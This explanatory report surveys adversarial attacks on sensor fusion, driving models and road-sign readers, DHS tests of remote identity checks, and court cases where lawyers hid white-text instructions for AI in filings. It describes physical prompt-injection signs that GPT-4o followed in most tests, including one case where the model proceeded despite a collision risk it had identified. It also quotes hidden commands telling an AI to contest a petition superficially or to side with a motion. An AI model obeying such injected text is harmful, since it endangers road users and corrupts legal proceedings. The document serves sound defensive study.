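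The best paper at the same conference, by Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, described an attack on both lidar and cameras. They covered the sensor with a film that bends incoming light, so that objects appeared to be in the wrong direction. They tested this in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees badly affected lane detection and the lidar-based estimate of the car's movement. It would also make an object 10 metres straight ahead appear about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane. The researchers warned that a car might cross into the opposite lane.

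The detectors' confidence scores hardly changed, because a displaced car still looks like a car. A system that relied on low confidence as a warning would therefore have been unlikely to stop. The attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to touch the car, as Laskov (2026) pointed out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Calipari and colleagues also proposed looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense, for instance whether the lanes match the direction of travel.

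### When sensors have to agree

Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, is the defence that researchers recommend most readily. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 30 per cent of the time and the lidar 30 per cent of the time, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, hiding a real obstacle requires fooling both, which works 9 per cent of the time, while creating a phantom obstacle requires fooling only one, which works 51 per cent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the two percentages swap. Designers therefore have to choose which kind of error fusion should mainly guard against.

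Engineers combine sensors in two main ways. In early fusion, the software merges data from the sensors before it looks for objects. In late fusion, separate detectors produce boxes around objects, and the software projects the lidar's box *b*L onto the camera image and compares it with the camera's box *b*C. It treats them as the same object if

IoU(Proj(*b*L), *b*C) > τ,

where IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold.

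Simple attacks do badly against systems that combine several sensors. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that existing methods of injecting false lidar points could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on the camera alone had little effect in cars with several sensors, and that compromising lidar does the most damage. Its proposed defences include a monitor that estimates how likely a disagreement between sensors would be without an attack.

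Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids such disagreement. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. False lidar points along the line of sight to a real car can therefore match the camera's unaltered view of that car while giving it the wrong distance. This "frustum attack", named after the wedge of space behind a box in an image, worked on all eight perception algorithms they tested, including those that used fusion. They could sustain it over successive frames, so it also caused tracking errors and affected how the attacked car drove.

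Another approach is to fool both camera and lidar with one physical object, which breaks the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Poster*, studied objects meant to be invisible to both. Multiple cameras are even less independent of each other, since they use the same kind of image and often the same model. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) presents a camouflage attack on systems that combine several camera views into a top-down map.

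Khan and colleagues also tested early fusion in simulation. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded road scenes and added lidar points at the matching position, which produced a phantom pedestrian. This is weak evidence of a new vulnerability, because the pictures came from real pedestrians and the points were as dense as real ones, so a working detector should report a person. The simulation also assumed that an attacker could produce both signals at the same place and moment on a road, which is the hard part. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that distance, sunlight, camera filters and the lidar's timing could all prevent this.

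Only seven of the 48 reviewed studies attacked systems with sensor fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed defences involving several sensors, often without testing whether these would stop the attack. Attacks that assumed no inside knowledge mostly targeted cameras, while those on lidar and radar usually assumed full access to the model. There is therefore good evidence that fusion can fail, but little on how often an outsider could make it fail in traffic.

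### Written commands on signs

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Unlike an ordinary sign classifier, such a model can read an improvised notice about a closed road. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models would also follow instructions on a sign put up by an attacker, which is a physical form of prompt injection.

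The researchers tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5. One test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about pictures from six cameras and then has it choose an action. The pictures came from recorded drives, with the sign added digitally. In a second test, a small indoor robot car faced another robot blocking its way, and the researchers photographed real printed signs with the car's camera. A program had searched for sign wording and colours that worked across many scenes. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted.

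| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded road scenes | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Recorded road scenes | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

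The program had not used the table's road scenes in its search, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera will see. GPT-4o followed the attack's instructions more often than InternVL2.5, probably because it reads text better. InternVL2.5 gave the wrong command in a third of the road scenes even without an attack, which would make it unsuitable for driving.

These rates count commands given in response to still pictures, so they don't show whether a moving car would have hit anything. The model might also change its command as a sign comes gradually into view. The study's only continuous test involved a simulated drone choosing between two roofs. The drone always landed on the safe roof without the attack, but a sign diverted it to the unsafe one in 92 per cent of runs.

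Both models are now old, and neither had special training for driving. Subramanian found that recent large models resist simple injected notes well when they grade text, but that result may not carry over to signs, because a driving model is supposed to follow many of the signs it sees.

GPT-4o sometimes resisted. When shown a plain sign with an instruction to proceed, it stopped because pedestrians were crossing. In one robot test, though, it identified a collision risk in moving forward but proceeded because the sign suggested this was safe. An ordinary distance sensor able to apply the brakes could have prevented that collision regardless of the sign.

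Telling the model to ignore all text would remove much of the reason for using it. Road workers and police officers sometimes direct traffic with signs, and a car cannot check their credentials. Burbano and colleagues concluded that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances. This aim is reasonable, but it relies on the same learned judgement that the attack targets.

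### Models that drive from camera to steering

In conventional driving software, the perception system gives the planner a human-readable list of objects. Engineers can write rules for that list, such as keeping a detected stop sign on it until the car has passed the sign. An end-to-end model learns the whole task, from sensor data to path or steering, and its internal stages pass along numbers with no assigned meaning. Engineers can still limit the final speed or steering angle, but they have fewer places to add checks before that point.

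*AD²* (2026) examines such models in closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the camera records next. This can make errors grow. If a false image moves the car slightly towards the edge of its lane, the camera next records an unusual view, which the model may handle worse. The paper proposes a separate detector for manipulated images, which restores one of the checks that the end-to-end design removed. As with the detectors for synthetic speech, developers would need to test it on attacks that were not in its training data.

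The case for the newer models is that they process the whole scene. They might therefore detect that a speed limit of 100 makes no sense outside a school, which a classifier cannot do from a cropped picture of the sign. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests this idea on Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, models from the chipmaker Nvidia that generate a written explanation of their reasoning as they choose a path. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the path succeeded 72 per cent of the time against Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent against Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on the meaning of the reasoning succeeded 48 to 62 per cent of the time against Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 per cent against Alpamayo 1.5.

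These rates count changed outputs rather than crashes. In runs that were already unsafe without an attack, the attacks made the car enter the wrong lane or leave the road sooner. The newer version was easier to slow down by interfering with its reasoning, although no attack stopped it from reasoning. Its better resistance elsewhere suggests that training can help, but an attack success rate of 48 per cent is still very high for a system that steers a car.

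Using more context also gives an attacker more inputs to manipulate, including the behaviour of other traffic. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes how one vehicle can lead a camera-based driving model off its intended route by repeatedly influencing its decisions while appearing to drive normally. The study includes a physical test with a small model car. In a simulated highway benchmark by Emamy and colleagues, also presented at VehicleSec, a car trained to attack another raised that car's rate of failed trips by 10 percentage points. Sensor fusion would not have helped, because the attacking car used only ordinary driving manoeuvres and every sensor detected them correctly.

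## Independent tests of identity checks and cars on sale

Laboratory attacks mostly target research models, published detectors and simulated cars. But banks and drivers buy finished products, whose makers may have added defences or trained on private data. Outsiders can rarely test these products side by side. Two exceptions are a US government programme for remote identity checks and a university study that drove four production cars past altered road signs.

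### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally at the Maryland Test Facility, mainly in 2025, and published the results in 2026. Companies submitted software to three tracks. For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal.

| Track | Systems tested | Systems that met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
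| Matching a selfie to the portrait on an identity document | 16 | 10 |
| Telling genuine documents from counterfeits | 7 | 1 |
| Telling live faces from copies (liveness) | 18 | 2 |

Each track tested one stage separately, so the liveness results show how often the liveness check alone accepted attacks (APCER). The programme did not measure the corresponding rate for a complete identity check (IAPAR).

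DHS publishes results under aliases such as PAD-P 9, and companies can reveal which alias is theirs. Those that have done so mostly had good results to advertise, so poor results tend to remain anonymous.

An earlier programme, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, had the same three tracks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* summarises its results. The two programmes used different software and different attacks, so differences in their results do not show that products got better or worse.

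### Strangers and look-alikes

For the matching track, 1,632 volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. To meet the thresholds, a system could wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of genuine users and wrongly match at most 0.05 per cent of impostors. The goals were stricter, at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, and five of the 16 systems met all the goals.

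Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems rejected more than half of the genuine users. Some software failed before it compared any faces, while cropping the portrait from the picture of the card. In the earlier programme, this step caused 55 per cent of all errors.

The best systems almost never confused two strangers. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* reports that the company's system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. A test facility can easily make that many comparisons with 1,632 volunteers, because comparing each volunteer's selfie with every other volunteer's document, on three phones, gives 1,632 × 1,631 × 3, or just under 8 million.

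A thief using a stolen licence would choose one from someone who looks like them. DHS also counted false matches between people of similar age, sex and race. On the median system, these were about 11 times as common as false matches between random strangers; the earlier programme had found them ten times as common. Only three of the 16 systems kept their false match rate for similar people below 0.01 per cent.

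Shufti, whose system met all the ordinary goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or one in 5,000. If a criminal held 1,000 stolen licences from people of the criminal's age group, sex and race, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one licence would match the criminal's face would be 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The true chance may be higher, because DHS paired people by demographic group, not facial resemblance, and a criminal could choose the licences with the most similar photos.

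### Counterfeit licences

Document checking was the weakest stage. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) described a test that used genuine and counterfeit cards photographed with smartphones. A DHS forensic laboratory supplied the counterfeits. Five of the seven systems exceeded the limit on accepting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

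The best system, from Microblink, accepted 0.88 per cent of fake documents and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine ones. Incode's system rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.79 per cent of fake ones. These rates come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

Vendors' summaries of these results need checking. Incode advertises the "lowest document fraud rate" in the test, citing its DFRR. DFRR is the document false rejection rate, the share of genuine documents rejected. Incode did have the lowest DFRR, but that rate doesn't measure how well a system detects fraud.

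Another system, known only as DVS 4, rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents but accepted more than 10 per cent of fakes, making it over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a real licence. *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar by Microblink, the winning company, reports that nearly half the systems did no better than chance.

The earlier programme tested 12 document checkers on 1,000 real cards and 1,000 fakes but never published detailed results. It found that accuracy depended on the state that issued the card and the phone that photographed it. A bank with customers in many states would want its supplier's results for each state. Microblink says the new test covers more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California.

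### Live faces and copies

The liveness track used 645 volunteers and three classes of presentation attack, which Paravision (2026) describes:

- Class A attacks take little effort, such as a printed photo or a video replayed on a screen.
- Class B attacks take moderate effort, such as a mask or a cut-out photo.
- Class C attacks need specialised hardware or expensive materials.

DHS divided the software into 12 passive systems, which work from the image alone, and six active ones, which usually ask the user to move or respond. It ran the passive systems on samples it had already collected, but had people use each active system from start to finish. Identy.io, which entered the active track, says its product requires no gestures, so the "active" label partly reflects how DHS ran the test.

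Of the 12 passive systems, only Paravision's met the attack threshold, accepting 1.7 per cent of attacks. Only two of the other 11 came close, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Paravision says the next-best passive system accepted eight times as many attacks as its own. Three of the six active systems met the threshold, and one of them, Identy.io's, accepted no attacks.

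Expensive attacks were not always the most effective. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every Class C attack but still missed the threshold, so the attacks that beat it must have come from the two cheaper classes. Perhaps its training had included fewer such fakes. Identy.io also says that several systems were vulnerable to Class A attacks.

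According to Incode, DHS published each system's result for the kind of attack that the system handled worst. A system that stopped three kinds completely and let through 13 per cent of a fourth would have a published rate of 13 per cent. Incode has a motive for stressing this, because its own passive system came a distant second to Paravision's, but the worst case is the right result to report for security.

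It also means that each rate may rest on few attempts. The published rates are consistent with about 60 attempts for each kind of attack, because one success in 60 is 1.7 per cent, two are 3.3 per cent and eight are 13.3 per cent. If so, Paravision's true rate for its worst kind of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 9 per cent, and Identy.io's could be nearly 5 per cent despite its published rate of zero. Liveness tests cannot reach the millions of comparisons possible in a matching test, because someone has to make each mask and hold it up to the phone.

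In the earlier programme, active systems wrongly rejected 9 per cent of honest users aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. Paravision says that DHS again found higher error rates among older people on some active systems in 2025. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), co-written by a DHS researcher, reports that commercial liveness checks made about four times as many errors in low light, and that having the app take the picture automatically roughly doubled the odds of an error.

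### A million applicants

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how many applicants are honest. Suppose a million people apply for accounts through Paravision's liveness check, and 1 per cent of them are fraudsters who all use a presentation attack. Of those 10,000 fraudsters, the check accepts 1.7 per cent, or 170, and refuses 9,830. It also refuses 0.5 per cent of the 990,000 honest applicants, which is 4,950 people. About a third of the 14,780 refusals are therefore mistakes.

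The table repeats the calculation for the two active systems whose makers have published the most favourable results.

| System | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Honest users refused (BPCER) | Frauds passed | Honest people refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 170 | 4,950 | 33% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 330 | 47,520 | 83% |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% | 0 | 59,400 | 86% |

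Choosing Identy.io over Paravision would stop 170 more frauds but turn away 54,450 more honest people, or about 320 for each additional fraud stopped. That would be worthwhile for a bank if a fraudulent account cost it more than 320 times as much as rechecking an honest customer. The 6 per cent figure is the rate at which Identy.io refuses honest people on iPhones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) gives a rate of 3.4 per cent on Android phones, which would reduce Identy.io's total refusals of honest people to 33,660.

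Speed is harder to compare because DHS timed only the software's processing for passive systems, but the whole transaction, including the user's actions, for active ones. Paravision advertises its 2.3 seconds as about ten times faster than the best active system's 23 seconds, which compares these two different measurements.

The earlier programme had a similar trade-off. Two passive systems stopped every attack, but one of them exceeded the limit for rejecting honest users on all three phones tested, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

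If only one in 1,000 applicants were a fraudster, Paravision's check would pass 17 frauds and still refuse 4,995 honest people for every million applicants. Honest people would make up 84 per cent of all refusals, although the software's error rates had not changed. Staff reviewing refusals would find that most of the applicants were honest, which could tempt them to approve everyone.

In practice, most banks would let a refused customer try again, so many of the 4,950 would eventually get through, but fraudsters can try again too. The 170 fraudsters who passed would still have to get past the face match, the document check and the record lookup, so the number of fraudulent accounts would be lower.

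The calculation assumes that every fraudster presents a copy of someone else's face. A fraudster could instead present a forged licence with their own portrait and the victim's name. The liveness check and the face matcher would not detect this, because the fraudster is a live person who matches the photo. If all 10,000 fraudsters did this, Microblink's document check would pass 88 of them and Incode's 1,379. The document check is the weakest of the three stages, but it is the only one that guards against this fraud. Apart from that check, the bank would depend on looking up the details in official records.

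Adding stages also increases the number of honest applicants who are refused. If applicants had to pass the best document check, Paravision's face matcher and Paravision's liveness check, and errors at each stage were independent, about 3.7 per cent of honest applicants, or nearly 37,000 of the 990,000, would fail at least one.

### Injected video and the extension to deepfakes

Paravision's 1.7 per cent figure covers fakes shown to a camera. It may not hold for media injection, which involves no physical fake. Identy.io argues that a passive system working on images already captured cannot protect the capture itself. The company sells a product that protects the capture, but its technical point is sound and applies to any liveness check that relies on the picture alone.

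If a tenth of the 10,000 fraudsters switched to injected video and half of their attempts passed, the number of frauds passed would rise from 170 to 653, even though the liveness check would be as good against masks and photos as before. The 50 per cent pass rate is invented, because the 2025 results include no rate for injection.

In September, Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) reported that DHS was widening the programme to explicitly cover AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. According to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026), the second round's benchmarks include deepfake detection, and DHS plans to name the companies behind the results in the third round. Buyers could then look up which products did badly.

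A test of deepfake detection does not fully measure resistance to injection, because a fraudster can inject a genuine recording of the victim, which contains nothing synthetic to detect. A fraudster can also use a deepfake without injection, by playing it on a screen in front of the camera, which is called a presentation attack. To measure resistance to injection properly, testers would have to attack the complete app on a phone they control and count how often the injected video reached the bank as if it had come from the camera.

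### Published sign attacks on four production cars

Carmakers do not submit their sign readers to a public programme like this one, so researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University borrowed or rented cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper says only that the four were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Earlier tests of published sign attacks on commercial cars had each used one model.

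Wang and colleagues chose three methods of hiding a sign, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Each method's inventors had shown that a pattern computed with one detector could also fool others. An attack on a commercial car needs this property, called transfer, because the attacker cannot see the model inside the car. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the inventors had released their code. They computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors and printed it as a sticker for a full-size stop sign or 25 mph sign.

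They then drove each car past the signs three times for each combination, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Attack tests that succeeded | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
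| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 tests failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the 51.6 per cent average the inventors had reported for transfer between research models.

Results on research models did not reliably predict which attacks would fool the cars. Two attacks fooled C2 despite reported transfer rates of only 19 and 46 per cent. The third fooled none of the cars, although its inventors had reported a rate of 90 per cent and demonstrated the attack on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Because C2's software is closed, Wang and colleagues could not establish why the car was so vulnerable to two of the patterns. They informed the manufacturer.

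Poor transfer between car models protects drivers in general more than it protects owners of C2. An attacker could rent a C2, try a handful of patterns in an empty car park, and then target every car with the same software using the pattern that worked. The same sticker would probably fail against a random passing car.

Each test had only three runs, so an attack that failed in all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Wang and colleagues replied that no test gave a mixed result and that a car has several chances to detect a sign as it approaches, so more runs would probably have changed little. That is plausible for the sunny rooftop where they tested, but the argument doesn't extend to rain or dusk.

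The researchers also claim that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, although the researchers tested one model each from four of them. This extrapolation is risky, because an attack that hid one kind of sign from C2 every time did not hide the other kind.

### Cars that remember signs

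Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory long after an ordinary tracker would have dropped it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

This memory makes sense for driving, because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry briefly blocks the view, and a new speed limit starts at the sign, not where the camera first sees it. Because the car remembers signs, a pattern meant to hide one has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while a pattern meant to plant a false sign only has to work once.

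Suppose the car has *m* chances to detect a sign, and that a hiding pattern works at chance *i* with probability *hᵢ*. If the chances are independent, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach with probability

*h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *hₘ*.

If a false sign fools the car at chance *i* with probability *aᵢ*, the car stores it at some point with probability

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *aₘ*).

A typical camera records 20 frames per second. A pattern that hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it for a full second. A false sign that works in only 10 per cent of frames has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting into the car's memory in that time.

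Real frames are not fully independent, and the table shows how much this matters. In the last row, the whole approach counts as a single chance.

| Independent chances | Hiding a sign at 90% per chance | Planting a false sign at 10% per chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues treated the number of chances as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. They estimated *t* at no more than a second. They then applied the formulas to the published attacks, using detectors the attacks were designed to fool.

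The 2018 attack hid a stop sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but in only 10 per cent of those taken between 5 and 10 metres away. A car that remembers the signs it detects needs only one such gap to register the stop sign, and the attack had an estimated 6.6 per cent chance of hiding it for the whole approach. The 2019 attack had two versions. The hiding version worked in 87 per cent of frames and had an estimated 45 per cent chance of working over the whole approach. The false-sign version worked in only about a third as many frames but had an estimated 88 per cent chance, so comparing the two frame by frame would rank them in the wrong order.

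The results from the four cars do not show that memory protected them. C1 resisted every attack without such a memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has one. The simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that patterns computed on public detectors rarely fool the detectors in these cars at all. Memory would make hiding harder still, but the evidence for that comes from the calculation, not from these tests.

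The slow test speed also favoured the cars that remember signs, because it gave them more time to detect one. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 miles per hour, but about 2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If it had one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the pattern had a 90 per cent probability of preventing detection each time, the sign would stay hidden throughout 25 per cent of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 81 per cent at 30.

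Requiring more than one detection before the car stores a sign would make false signs harder to plant but real signs easier to hide, a trade-off that also arises when combining cameras and lidar. If the car needs at least three detections in 20 independent frames, the false sign that works in 10 per cent of frames would succeed 32 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent when one detection is enough. The hiding pattern that works in 90 per cent of frames would succeed 68 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

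Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so they did not test whether a false sign would really be easier to plant. They also left out attacks that change one sign into another, such as a speed limit of 25 into a higher one. The outcome of those attacks would depend on whether the car uses the first reading it stored or the latest one. They recorded what the display showed, which is what the driver sees in a driver-assistance system, but did not measure whether a car would have braked or sped up.

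### Public tests of court tools

It is unclear whether any court's AI tool has had a comparable public test. The closest is PromptArmor's attack using one planted text on one commercial product, the legal assistant Vincent.

Court tools are harder to test in one respect, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what belongs in a summary of a petition, whereas a licence is either genuine or counterfeit. Testers could have each tool summarise the same case file with and without an instruction hidden in one side's document, then ask lawyers who did not know which was which whether the two summaries differed in a way that favoured that side. Having the tool summarise the clean file repeatedly would show how much its summaries vary without a hidden instruction. If none of 300 hidden instructions biased a summary, testers could be 95 per cent confident that instructions of the kind they tried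 succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

A court that screens filings for hidden instructions would also need to know how often the filter wrongly flags honest filings. Suppose one petition in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a filter catches them all but also flags one honest petition in 1,000. It would flag about ten honest petitions for each one with a hidden instruction. A lawyer wrongly suspected of manipulating a court has more to lose than a wrongly refused bank customer, who can be asked to take another selfie.

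## Reported cases of hidden instructions in court filings

In 2026, judges in Brazil and then in the United States began punishing people who hid instructions for AI in court filings. As of early December, no public ruling appears to confirm that such an instruction changed a decision.

### White text in a labour claim in Pará

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers whose petition contained white text on a white background. The text told any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other command the AI received. The lawyers' client was claiming R$842,500 in severance pay, overtime and other sums. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes the ruling at length.

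The wording suggests that the instruction was aimed at AI used by the employer's lawyer, although press reports usually describe it as an attack on the court's AI. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant "contests" a petition by filing a written defence, so the instruction makes most sense if the lawyers expected their opponent to draft that defence with AI. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, gives the same interpretation. Sagin thought the instruction might also have distorted a draft ruling.

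According to JetStream Security, the labour courts' drafting tool, Galileu, identified the text while the judge was using it to review the petition. Sagin says instead that the court noticed something odd about the document and changed the font colour to reveal the words. Both accounts may be true, since a judge alerted by the software would still have had to change the colour to see the text on the page. The instruction had no effect on the case. The employer never filed a defence, and the judge upheld the claim in part.

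The judge applied the civil procedure code's rules on good faith and on acts that offend the dignity of justice, which resemble contempt of court. The code allows a fine of up to 20 per cent of the claim. The judge set it at 10 per cent, about R$84,250 ($16,000), made the two lawyers jointly liable and reported them to the bar. The code normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection does not cover sabotaging the judicial system. The judge treated the offence as complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any software followed the hidden instructions.

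### More cases in Brazil

Other cases soon followed. Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026) mentions a civil judge in São Paulo who found hidden instructions in a claim against a bank and ordered the lawyer to explain them. In June, a judge in Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

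In Bahia, a lawyer hid a prompt in a court filing to influence Galileu, a court AI system. The OECD AI incident database entry *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* reports that Galileu detected the text and that its output was unaffected. The regional labour court fined the lawyer for breaching legal and ethical duties.

Less is known about what happened in Minas Gerais. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* reports that lawyers aimed hidden commands at AI systems used by the state court, and that sanctions followed, along with ethics and criminal investigations. The entry's machine-written summary does not give the wording of the commands or explain how the court found them. The entry classes the events as realised harm, but its evidence is the fines and investigations rather than any change in an AI system's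 output. The Bahia entry likewise counts the attempt itself as harm.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The first known American sanction for hiding instructions in a court filing came from the Connecticut Superior Court on 6 August 2026. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, was suing a company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July, the plaintiff filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to respond properly. As 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes, the motion contained instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model reviewing it to agree with it and help reverse the clerk's denial of an earlier motion.

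Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text by noticing unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no AI output to change. Spader did use AI in preparing the sanctions decision. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes his explanation that Google's Gemini translated the Pará ruling and that Westlaw's AI features helped check the legal authorities.

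After the court warned against concealing text, the plaintiff did it twice more, the second time on the morning of the hearing. These later messages were jokes and a link to a cartoon clip. The plaintiff said the original instructions were an "audit" of whether the court was using AI, and told 404 Media that either no AI would read the filing and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would read it and its use would be exposed. This omits the most important outcome, in which an AI follows the instruction and nobody notices. A genuine audit could have used an instruction that favoured neither side.

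Connecticut's new court rules on AI deal with unreliable output, such as invented citations, and do not mention hidden input. Spader therefore relied on the good-faith certification that accompanies every filing, the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He cited the Pará ruling only as an illustration.

The plaintiff must now file on paper instead of electronically, but the case continues. Spader called this sanction the narrowest measure that would reliably work. The plaintiff objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning. That is true, but white text on white paper and hidden metadata would not, so the sanction removes the least visible methods.

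404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored them. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT resists hidden instructions, because it was a single test, the motion may have failed on its merits, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

### A message the other side cannot answer

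Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message that one side sends to the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts generally forbid these because the other side has no chance to correct or answer them. In *Elliott*, the defendant's lawyer would have seen an ordinary motion, while any software that extracted its text would also have received a request to side with the plaintiff. The plaintiff could have openly raised the court's possible use of AI, and Spader treated the decision to hide the text as evidence of bad intent. He also asked readers to imagine a party using an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror.

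The comparison explains why it did not matter that the court used no AI. A private letter to a judge is improper even if the judge throws it away unopened. The comparison fits less well when the target is the opponent's software, as it probably was in Pará, because the message is then not meant for the court. Spader's ruling covers this situation too, since it condemns hidden instructions meant to mislead any reader's AI tools.

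Visible persuasion is harder to fit into the comparison. If a lawyer chose the wording that best swayed a model such as Jev, a ban on concealed text would not apply, because the other side could still read every word and reply. Only the reason for choosing the wording would be secret.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions a warning from Louisiana, a year before *Elliott*, about the risk to opponents' software. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in that state, has argued that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden instructions into a lawyer's review tool. Schlegel wants tools to show suspicious text to a person, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells such a tool.

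### Cases at Brazil's Supreme Court

In September, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court voted to fine a lawyer for hiding instructions in a filing. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) called it the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted hiding the instructions and blamed "anguish". Zanin denied using AI to write votes. That would rule out one way for hidden instructions to change a decision, but they might still do so through Victor, a tool the court has used since 2018 to classify appeals.

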